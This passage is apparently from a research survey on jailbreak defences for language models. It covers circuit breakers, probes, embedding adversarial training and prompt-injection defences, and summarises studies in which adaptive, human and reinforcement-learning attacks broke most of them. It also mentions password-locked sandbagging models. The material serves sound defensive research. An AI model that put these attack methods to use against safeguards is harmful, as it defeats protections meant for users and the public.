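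The proof relies on a standard type of cryptographic assumption, and it shows only that some models can't be protected by any fast prompt filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, because it solves hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. Filtering the output would often be easier, because the harmful answer may be in plain text. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail too, but only where judging the harm is itself too hard, as it might be for a complex business plan. Both proofs apply to filters outside the model, and leave open whether a defence that uses the model's internal states could do better.

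## Defences that change internal representations

However an attacker asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions, a successful jailbreak ends with the model writing them. If the model passes through similar internal states each time, a defender can disrupt those states without knowing the attacker's prompt in advance. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers on this principle. They argue that a defender then has to cover only a well-defined set of harmful outputs, rather than every input that could trigger them.

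Such a defence works only if new jailbreaks lead to the same internal states as the harmful text in the defender's training data, and if the model can't write harmful text from other states. An attacker who knows the defence will look for cases where either condition fails.

### Representation rerouting

The training method behind circuit breakers is called representation rerouting. It uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the developer trains the other by adjusting a small number of added weights.

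The training data consist of a circuit breaker set and a retain set. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers without the requests that prompted them. Zou and colleagues delete the requests because Llama 3 has learned to refuse them, so including them would tend to produce the internal states of a refusal. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before: ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, refusals of harmful requests.

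Both copies read a batch from each set, and the developer compares their internal vectors at chosen layers (10 and 20 for Llama 3). At step t of T, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_s, h'_s)\big) + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\|h_r-h'_r\|_2$$

Here h is a vector in the frozen copy and h′ is the corresponding vector in the trained copy. The subscript s marks text from the circuit breaker set, r marks text from the retain set, and α sets the overall strength.

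The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a harmful text gives the vector (3, 4) in the frozen copy. If the trained copy has (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If it has (4, −3), the two vectors are perpendicular and the loss is zero. A vector of (−3, −4) would make the cosine −1, but ReLU would keep the loss at zero, so training doesn't push the vector past perpendicular. The loss pushes harmful states away from their original direction without specifying a new one.

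The second term, the retain loss, is the distance between the two copies' vectors on text whose vectors should not change. The weights on the two terms always add to α. *AmpleGCG-Plus*, a 2024 paper on a suffix attack, describes applying the defence to Llama-2-7B-Chat with α set to 10 and 150 training steps. With these settings, the weights are 10 for rerouting and 0 for retaining at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 each at the end. The retain term isn't needed at first, because the two copies begin with identical vectors.

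Zou and colleagues examined the trained Llama 3's internal vectors as it processed a prefilled opening of instructions for making an illegal drug. From layer 10 onwards, the vectors pointed in different directions from the original model's before the trained model had generated any text of its own. They were also often much longer, although the training did not require this.

### The reported results

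Zou and colleagues tested the defence on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that comes with a judge model, and checked the judge's decisions by hand. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last row gives its score on MT-Bench, which rates a chatbot's answers to ordinary instructions out of ten.

| Test | Original model | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4% | 1.2% |
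| PAIR, which rewrites the prompt | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Direct edits to internal states | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of ten settings | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.05 | 8.00 |

Rerouting also generalised better than adversarial training on tokens. GCG attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time against a Mistral model trained to resist them, compared with 11.2% against a Mistral model with rerouting. PAIR attacks, which the adversarially trained model had not seen in training, succeeded against it 59.9% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the rerouted model. The adversarially trained model scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, while the rerouted model scored 7.53, close to its original 7.60.

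The protection depends on which harms the training data cover. When Zou and colleagues trained models on one category of harm at a time, each model was robust mainly within its own category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities improved robustness in other categories more than training on cybercrime did.

The PGD attack on images was tested on a vision-language model built on Mistral, with 133 harmful requests. The model with circuit breakers complied 84% less often than the original, and its scores on ordinary image tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original's. The 84% is relative to the original model's compliance rate, so it isn't the share of attacks that failed. In a further experiment, Llama 3 had to begin its reply with the name of a software function that would carry out a harmful action. Circuit breakers cut compliance in this experiment by more than 80%.

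### Probes as a rival

A simpler defence might use the same information as circuit breakers. Fabien Roger, who gave feedback on the circuit breakers paper, argued that a model can scramble its internal states on harmful text only if it first recognises the text as harmful. A developer could use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to detect that recognition and stop the answer. Before the circuit breakers code was released, Roger gave a 70% chance that a good probe trained on the same data would match or beat circuit breakers.

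Zou and colleagues then ran the comparison. Their linear probe gives each token of the answer a score, and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if

$$\max_t\,(w\cdot h_t + b) > c$$

where hₜ is the internal vector at token t, w and b are the probe's learned weights, and c is a threshold. They chose the threshold so that the probe and rerouting caused about the same number of refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They also tried a probe that is itself a small neural network.

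| Defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals on WildChat | Average attack success, five settings |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond refusal training | 2.2% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Neural-network probe | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 6.2% | 3.1% |

Roger accepted that his forecast had been wrong. The test had even favoured the probes, because the attacks didn't target them, whereas any gradient attack on the rerouted model has to work through the defence. That may also make the gradients less useful, which would be a form of masking. Roger still expected probes to match rerouting if developers put as much effort into tuning them. He also noticed that the rerouted Llama 3 usually refused straight away and seldom stopped partway through an answer. Its robustness may therefore come more from recognising harmful prompts than from the many steps of generation that Zou and colleagues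 emphasise.

Two of his other forecasts were more accurate. He gave even odds that within three months someone would find good text jailbreaks for the public version of Cygnet, a Llama 3 model that combines circuit breakers with related methods. Human testers did so by August 2024. He also thought it 70% likely that, a year later, no AI lab would be using anything closer to circuit breakers than to probes and adversarial training. It is hard to check what every lab uses, but Anthropic, at least, chose probes.

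Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier. The system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. These are the company's own figures. The safeguards focus on a few extreme dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons.

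Detectors that read internal states can still fail when an attacker optimises against them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that such attacks succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against a detector with a reported attack success rate of 0%. The paper also proposes a replacement that checks several layers and token positions. The strongest attack its inventors tried succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

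### Adversarial training on embeddings

Another way to act inside the model is to move adversarial training from tokens to embeddings. GCG is too slow to supply fresh attacks for every batch, but an embedding attack takes only a few gradient steps. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used ten steps per attack and trained the model to minimize

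$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid E+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

E is the embeddings of a harmful request, and δ is the attack's perturbation. The first term makes a refusal y more probable under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer ŷ less probable. The third keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary prompts xᵤ with good answers yᵤ. The attack may move each token's embedding by only a small fraction of the average embedding's length, 5% to 10% for most of the models. The method is the min-max training that image researchers use, with embeddings in place of pixels, except that the attacker wants one particular harmful answer rather than any mistake.

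R2D2, the GCG-based method that produced the Mistral model above, needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to make one adversarial example. The embedding attack needs ten of each, about 1/128 as many passes in total. Updating the model on one batch took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding method. Xhonneux and colleagues put the difference over a whole training run at 299-fold.

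Much of the robustness to these perturbations carried over to text, even though swapping a token probably moves its embedding much further than the training allows. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models on 40 HarmBench requests with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks. Gemma and Zephyr became more robust to all three attacks. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests, compared with 40% for R2D2. But PAIR still succeeded often against Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini.

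A second version of the training replaces the three terms with a loss that compares the refusal with the harmful answer and keeps the model close to its original predictions. No attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained this way, but 40 requests are too few to establish a success rate near zero. An attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 about 5% of the time.

The attacks were necessary for the gain, because the same training without them made Gemma no more robust. Among variants of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG.

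However, the models partly learned the style of the training requests, which were mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their models and R2D2 refused requests worded as commands but accepted the same requests worded as polite questions, whether or not they were harmful. R2D2 even refused to tell a story. The new models refused far fewer harmless commands than R2D2, but they still relied on wording, and a human attacker can find that kind of weakness without gradients.

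Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden layers instead of the embeddings. It has the same speed advantage as perturbing embeddings, and it is similarly unclear whether the perturbations resemble the changes that real prompts cause inside the model.

### New tests of circuit breakers

The weakest part of the original evaluation was the embedding attack. In image classification, an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, so a rate of 9.6% made Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspect that the attack had been poor. They made three changes to it and tuned nothing:

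- They replaced plain gradient descent with steps that use only the gradient's signs, because the original attack was very sensitive to its step size.
- They started from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence and not from a row of x's, which the model had tended to go on repeating.
- They generated 20 responses during each attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rate against the rerouted Llama 3 from 9.6% to 51.7%, and the third raised it to 100%. For Mistral, the rates were 15.7%, 57.2% and 100%. Some of the last increase comes from having 20 chances. The same attack reached 100% against three models without circuit breakers, so under these conditions the defence made no measurable difference.

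Ordinary users can't submit embeddings, but token attacks improved too. GCG tries to force an agreeable opening, and circuit breakers are good at stopping a model that has begun that way. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* replaces this goal with the harm in the model's whole response:

$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim G(P)}\,[J(R)]$$

where R is a response that the model G produces from the prompt P, and J(R) is a judge model's estimate of how harmful it is. At each step, the attack scores a few responses and changes the suffix to favour the more harmful ones. On 200 HarmBench requests, with suffixes that started at 20 tokens, this raised GCG's success rate against the rerouted Llama 3 from 2% to 23%. On requests where the attack had already broken the original Llama 3, reusing the harmful answers as targets raised it to 50%, although the defended model often began to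 stutter late in its answers.

The new goal also raised the success rate against the undefended Llama 3, from 35% to 73%. Circuit breakers reduced that 73% to 23%, so they still prevented about two-thirds of the successes. This comparison gives a better idea of what they contribute than the original 2% does.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, by the research group Confirm Labs, describes a simpler gap. Every attack in the original evaluation that forced the opening of the model's reply used a sentence agreeing to help. When the attack aimed instead for the first item of a numbered list, the defence was "moderately" vulnerable. Confirm Labs demonstrated this on only one request, which is too few to measure how wide the gap is. A third attack, which chose tokens by their effect on the model's internal states, broke the defence easily, even when the prompt also had to read as fluent text.

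Confirm Labs also found that the defence raised the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on or-bench-80k, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. Zou and colleagues had measured an increase of only four percentage points on WildChat, but the two results are compatible because few WildChat prompts are near the boundary between acceptable and harmful. Together, they suggest that some of the robustness comes from moving that boundary. A fair comparison would adjust the undefended model until it also refused 38.5% of the or-bench-80k prompts, and then attack both models.

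Human attackers did better than most of the algorithms. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 through an ordinary chat window. The defences included rerouting, latent adversarial training and Cygnet. Up to three testers could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each, and human reviewers and a judge model checked the results. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests against Cygnet, for which Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate under every text attack. On the three open defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

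About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, so this result is partly about a different threat, multi-turn attacks, which any chatbot faces. Cygnet was also easier for people to break than the model with rerouting alone, although it had done better against automated attacks.

The most complete defeat of circuit breakers came a year later in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which attacked twelve defences. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts, updating its weights based on the score each prompt received. Against circuit breakers, the attack had a 100% success rate on HarmBench, and the researchers checked by hand that the successes weren't scoring errors by the judge.

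| Attack on a model with circuit breakers | What the attacker controls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack, Llama 3 | Embeddings | 9.6% |
| Schwinn and Geisler, Llama 3 | Embeddings, 20 responses | 100% |
| GCG, agreeable opening, Llama 3 | Suffix | 2% |
| GCG, judged harm, Llama 3 | Suffix | 23% |
| Li, Han and colleagues, Cygnet | Conversation with several turns | 70.4% |
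| Nasr and colleagues | Prompt, with large computing resources | 100% |

None of these tests repeated the PGD attack on images, so the 84% reduction is still the best evidence that circuit breakers protect a vision-language model. A stronger attack might well shrink that reduction, because the PGD attack tried to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, the same goal that made GCG look so weak.

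### Whether a broken defence is worth having

Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong test for a model that people can reach only through a company's service. The attacks are also of little use to someone who has the weights of a rerouted Llama 3, since that person could download the ordinary version instead. They matter more if a developer releases only the defended model. Schwinn and Geisler recommend them mainly for checking whether a claim of robustness is plausible. Here they correctly indicated that the defence was vulnerable, since text attacks later succeeded too.

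Defenders can also reply that making attacks harder is useful even if they eventually succeed. Nasr and colleagues didn't test this. They gave themselves large computing resources and say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a GPU cluster can break in a day offers no real security. That is the right standard for defences against a determined attacker who needs only one dangerous answer, but a developer may still value a defence that stops casual users.

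It is unclear from the available figures how much harder circuit breakers make attacks. Human testers needed an average of 13.9 minutes for a successful attack on the rerouted model and 17.3 minutes for the one with latent adversarial training, but without a time for the undefended model, we can't tell how much of this was due to the defence. *AmpleGCG-Plus* gives some idea of the benefit against a faster attack, which uses a model to generate many suffixes quickly. The attack failed on all 100 requests in the first test of a rerouted Llama 2, then succeeded on 10 of 520 in a larger test.

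### Independence from particular attacks

Researchers disagree about whether this defence is tied to particular attacks. Zou and colleagues call it "attack-agnostic" because it targets the internal states that lead to harmful output, whatever attack causes them. Li, Han and colleagues likewise counted rerouting and latent adversarial training as independent of any particular attack. Nasr and colleagues instead classify circuit breakers as training against existing attacks, a category of defences that they say generate adversarial examples and train on them.

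That description fits rerouting poorly, because rerouting trains on harmful answers rather than jailbreak prompts. But the method still depends partly on known attacks, because Zou and colleagues chose its settings by testing candidates on a fixed collection of HarmBench attacks. Nasr and colleagues' comparison to image classifiers is more convincing. Training made those classifiers lastingly robust only when the developer searched for the worst perturbation at every step. Rerouting involves no such search. Adversarial training on embeddings does, but only near the harmful requests in its training data.

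*AmpleGCG-Plus* suggests why rerouting sometimes fails. Unusual suffixes may produce internal states that the training never covered, so the model doesn't detect that the output is harmful. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a different attack, which restricts the format of the model's output, as many services let programmers do. Circuit breakers were "a meaningful single defense" against this attack on 50 requests, with no apparent loss of usefulness. They failed when the attacker also rewrote the prompt, which seems to have kept the usual harmful states from forming. If so, the assumption that all ways of eliciting a harmful answer produce the same states is wrong, or at least the training data capture only some of those states.

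Rerouting changes more than a model's first few words. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests it on models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed edit to the internal states recovered 99% of the hidden ability from a password-locked model without rerouting. After rerouting, the same edit recovered none of it, and even further training recovered at most 19%. This is probably because the later layers scramble the states again each time the model runs, undoing any fixed change made earlier. The paper limits its claim to fixed edits because attacks that adjust the embeddings for each prompt can still break circuit breakers.

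Newer methods try to intervene only when a prompt looks suspicious. *NeuroArmor* (2026) compares the internal states that a prompt produces with those of safe variants of the same prompt, and steers the model towards the safe states if the difference is large. The paper reports fewer successful attacks than with steering applied to every prompt, but harmless prompts near the boundary remain difficult, and tests with adaptive attacks revealed limits.

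### Internal defences for image classifiers

Image researchers have also tried to protect classifiers by changing their internal representations. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) describes a way to train a network so that its activations respond less to small changes in the input, and reports better results than earlier defences under a range of adaptive attacks. The MeanSparse filter also acts on a network's activations. Both methods are meant to keep the internal state correct when an attacker alters the image.

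Rerouting, as used in circuit breakers, depends on having an output that is always forbidden, so it has no direct equivalent for a classifier. A developer can scramble the states that lead to bomb-making instructions because the model never needs them. An attack on a classifier might alter a picture of a horse so that it is labelled "truck". Scrambling the states that lead to that label would stop the attack, but it would also stop the classifier from recognising real trucks.

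## Testing whether the attacks are weaker

An attack's success rate can be low because the model has few adversarial examples or because the attack failed to find them. The latter happened with circuit breakers, against which GCG succeeded only 2% of the time and a later attack succeeded every time. If most attacks on text generators are similarly weak, their low success rates overstate how much more robust text generators are than image classifiers.

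An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, while a mathematical proof gives a lower one:

$$\text{proved robustness} \;\le\; \text{true robustness} \;\le\; \text{robustness under the best known attack}$$

Newer attacks have barely lowered the upper limit on robustness for adversarially trained image classifiers, but have lowered it by more than 90 percentage points for some defended text generators.

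### Problems with a known solution

Carlini and colleagues separated the two explanations in 2023 by testing attacks on problems they knew had a solution. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote next. For example, the model almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it may write a closing bracket if "The first name [" comes before "Barack". The attack then had to find any preceding tokens that would produce the rare continuation.

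They chose continuations with a probability of about one in a million and let the attacks control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Brute force solves every case, because it found the solutions in the first place. The two searches that had done so poorly against Vicuna did poorly here too, even with extra tokens:

| Tokens the search could change | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
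| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

If one context in a million works, 256,000 random guesses (as many evaluations as a full GCG run) would solve about 23% of cases, twice ARCA's score at the original length.

The test used only GPT-2, and it was harder than the tasks these searches were built for because fixed text separated the attacker's tokens from the output. It shows that a failed search was poor evidence of robustness, but not that chatbots have adversarial prompts. To support their conjecture that a better text search would succeed, Carlini and colleagues therefore also relied on their image attacks, which had shown that some input embeddings make chatbots write toxic text.

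### Stronger searches on unchanged models

Results from GCG and its successors have since confirmed the conjecture for small open models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran several of these searches on 50 harmful requests, each time with a 20-token suffix. MAC and I-GCG are other groups' refinements of GCG, and I²-GCG is the paper's own. The table gives success rates against models with no added defence.

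| Model | GCG | MAC | I-GCG | I²-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The models, the requests and the suffix length were the same in every column, so GCG's failures on the two Llama models came from its search. However, the scoring was generous, because Chen and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals. A score of 100% therefore means that the model never refused, and some of the replies may have been useless.

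### Small errors that look like robustness

Chen and colleagues also tested four defences that involve no randomness. One is a filter that blocks prompts whose text is improbable, and the other three add protective wording to the prompt. When I²-GCG optimised its suffixes on the undefended chatbot, the defended versions still refused 70% to 100% of the requests. When it optimised them on the whole system, with full access to the defence, refusals fell to 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and defence, and to 2% in the other.

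To find out which parts of the attack mattered, they removed them one at a time. These tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the filter, and each search ran for up to 100 steps:

| Version of the attack | Average success over three runs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% |
| Ignores the filter while searching | 8.0% |
| Searches over tokens that differ from those the chatbot receives | 9.3% |
| Starts every search from the same suffix, not from an earlier result | 36.0% |
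| Uses gradients to shortlist swaps | 42.7% |

With 500 steps, the complete attack reached 99.3%.

A token mismatch is easy to introduce, since even an extra space before the suffix can change how the chatbot splits the text into tokens. An evaluator who overlooked the mismatch would report that the system resists 91% of attacks, when a correct attack defeats it almost every time.

More surprisingly, gradients made the attack worse. A filter that either accepts or blocks a prompt has no usable gradient, which probably explains part of the decline. The three runs with gradients succeeded 42%, 82% and 4% of the time, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Ben-Tov and Sharif had found that gradients help a little on models without a filter.

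Researchers can get different results from the same attack on the same model. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. They varied the markers around the user's message, the model's numerical precision and the characters the attack could use. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling one whitespace token cut success by 28%.

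Small test sets add further uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true success rate from 42% to 58%. Many comparisons between attacks or defences use fewer than 150 requests.

### Search algorithms against people

Nasr and colleagues ran the largest test of adaptive attacks on text defences, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, and an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work.

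In all four attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes a prompt, scores the result and improves on the best attempts. In the evolutionary search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts based on the target's responses, and another model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per task. The competition offered $20,000 in prizes across 40 prompt injection challenges.

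| Defence | How it works | Result of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Over 95% success |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96% to 98% success |
| StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | Train the model to ignore injected instructions | 100% and 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% success |
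| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

Circuit breakers were the twelfth defence. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, often because those evaluations used a fixed list of old attacks. Such a list can give misleading results even for a model without a defence. In one benchmark, the standard injection never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, while the evolutionary search succeeded on 75% of tasks.

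Nasr and colleagues could compare the evolutionary search with human participants on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them could attempt each combination while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search is therefore about as good as a capable individual, but it misses attacks that a crowd finds.

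For images, people have no such advantage. A short program can run PGD, which computes thousands of tiny pixel changes that nobody could choose by hand. Nasr and colleagues observe that such algorithms, which need little compute, broke image defences far more reliably than any person could. Text attacks rely on plausible excuses and changes of framing, which people are good at inventing and gradient-based methods are poor at finding. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a text defence is more like ordinary computer security, where experts design an attack for each system. Image researchers can be fairly confident in a result from AutoAttack, but no text attack offers the same assurance.

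*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested newer models with language models as the attackers. Across 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first message and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds, when the attacker could read the earlier replies. Some of this increase would occur without adaptation, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single automated attacker can miss most of a model's weaknesses.

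Independent tests of this kind may remain rare. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues point out that outsiders broke more than 50 defences in earlier robustness research. They thought this was unlikely to happen again for language models, because attacks on them require too much computing power. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences later that year, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had large computing resources.

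### Randomised defences and what a proof guarantees

Chen and colleagues also ran I²-GCG against three defences that randomly alter the prompt. Two mask or replace a quarter of the tokens, then have another model restore the text. The third, SmoothLLM, changes random characters. With these defences, the chatbots still refused 62% to 88% of the requests.

Randomness makes the search unreliable because each candidate suffix is tested on a different altered prompt, so a poor suffix can outscore a good one by luck. If the defence alters each token with a probability of 25%, it leaves all 20 suffix tokens untouched only about 0.3% of the time. Image researchers average over such randomness, but doing this for text takes a lot of computation. Testing 512 candidates on 100 altered prompts each would take 51,200 evaluations per step.

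Some of the protection may be real, since a suffix has to keep working after random changes, but Chen and colleagues suspect that most of it isn't. They argue that a detector should be easy to fool because 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. The argument is weaker for a whole chatbot, because a suffix that makes the request harmless also prevents a harmful answer.

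Since attacks couldn't settle the question, they calculated a lower limit, though for a simpler system. It is a detector that judges whether a prompt is harmful, and it doesn't generate an answer. Let g(x) be the share of randomly altered copies of the prompt x that the detector calls harmful. The system flags x if g(x) is at least a threshold τ. Suppose that it masks each token with probability β and that the attacker has substituted d tokens, giving the prompt x′. With probability βᵈ, the masks cover all d substitutions, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. It follows that

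$$g(x') \;\ge\; g(x) - (1-\beta^{d})$$

If β = 0.1 and g(x) is 0.995 for a request, g is at least 0.095 after one substitution and at least 0.005 after two. For three, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, which is below 0.005, so this request has a certified radius of two tokens.

With a detector built from GPT-4o and random replacement instead of masking, the average certified radius over 50 requests was 2.02. This means that, on average, an attacker provably can't hide a request from the detector by substituting about two tokens anywhere in it. The guarantee is based on a million altered copies of each request and holds with 99% confidence.

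The second result, 6.41 tokens, is for a detector built from Llama-3-8B with β = 0.25. To imitate a suffix attack, Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed, added padding at the end, and certified substitutions in all later tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover insertions or deletions, and 6.41 substitutions are far fewer than the 20 tokens in a typical suffix.

Both radii depend on the very low threshold. At 0.000046, the system flags a prompt if about one in 22,000 altered copies looks harmful, so checking one prompt would take tens of thousands of runs. In the examples where Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1, the average radius over the whole prompt fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts from one benchmark, and its false alarm rate on other prompts is unknown.

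A small radius is partly unavoidable for short requests. In the researchers' annotations, changing about three tokens usually removes the harmful meaning. No detector should flag a request once that meaning is gone, so 2.02 is close to the largest sensible radius.

### Judges that count harmless answers as successes

Weak attacks make text generators look more robust than they are, but faulty scoring can have the opposite effect. A language model usually does the scoring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with people on 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

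That result overstates how bad the judges are in general, because the researchers saved labour by showing people only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many obvious refusals. The judges are still unreliable on answers that look like successes, and those answers determine an attack success rate.

A judge's errors matter most for attacks that collect many answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, which may try thousands of variations of a request, benefited disproportionately from such errors. Hughes and colleagues included human checks in their original Best-of-N results, so these errors are more of a concern for later tests that rely on a judge alone. An attack that optimises the judge's score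 directly may also produce harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. The REINFORCE version of GCG optimises the score in this way, so some of its gains against circuit breakers may not be real.

A proposed correction is to multiply the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. If an attack appears to succeed on 80% of requests but only half of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 40%. This is an approximation, since precision differs between attacks and models.

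Judges also disagree with each other. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on 5.3 million answers and found that the measured success rate differed by up to 25% for some attacks. The gap also varied with the model under attack, so the choice of judge can change which of two models looks safer.

Rando and colleagues count these problems among the reasons robustness is harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes. People without expert knowledge can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also update their chatbots without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test on the same system. An image researcher, by contrast, can download a fixed classifier and compare its answers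 with known labels.

### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to understand robustness, rather than find flaws in real products, should study narrow, formally defined problems. The 8/255 limit gave image researchers such a problem. An equivalent for text might let the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix or make only a limited number of changes to a sentence.

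Schwinn and colleagues also propose simplifying the goal. A developer could forbid a model to write certain slurs, which a program can check without a judge, or train it to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. In the second case, as in the brute-force test of 2023, the evaluator would know that a solution exists, so a failed search would show that the attack is weak. But if only one exact phrase works and near misses have no effect, the search gets no feedback, and failing to find the phrase is little evidence about whether the attack can find ordinary jailbreaks.

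Beyer and colleagues also recommend that researchers running ordinary evaluations compare attacks at equal computing budgets, use more than one judge, check about a hundred answers by hand, and report how often a defence refuses harmless requests.

One argument against giving simple problems so much weight is that a defence that works on slurs or within a five-token limit may fail against a real attacker. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that the field has moved on because it is finally studying real security. Beyer and colleagues note that image generators improved quickly even though researchers measured them with flawed metrics, but image generators didn't face an opponent searching for the metrics' mistakes. A bounded text problem would also allow a fairer comparison with image classifiers, because both would then have a limit on the attack and a clear test of success.

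### Defeat by an unlimited attacker

Strong attacks have broken nearly every text defence that researchers have tested carefully, but this doesn't show that text generators are as fragile as image classifiers. The best image classifier's robust accuracy would also be zero without the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, so complete failure against an unlimited attacker can't show which kind of model is harder to attack. Text has no agreed limit that would allow a matching measurement.

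In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the same limit of 800 queries, their evolutionary search succeeded on between 47% and 100% of tasks, depending on the model and defence. Without a defence, it succeeded on every task against Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically after 13 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded on 75%, and the typical success took 58 queries. Adding Spotlighting lowered the rate for GPT-5 Mini to 47% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 99%. They expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, though it would still have taken more queries to attack.

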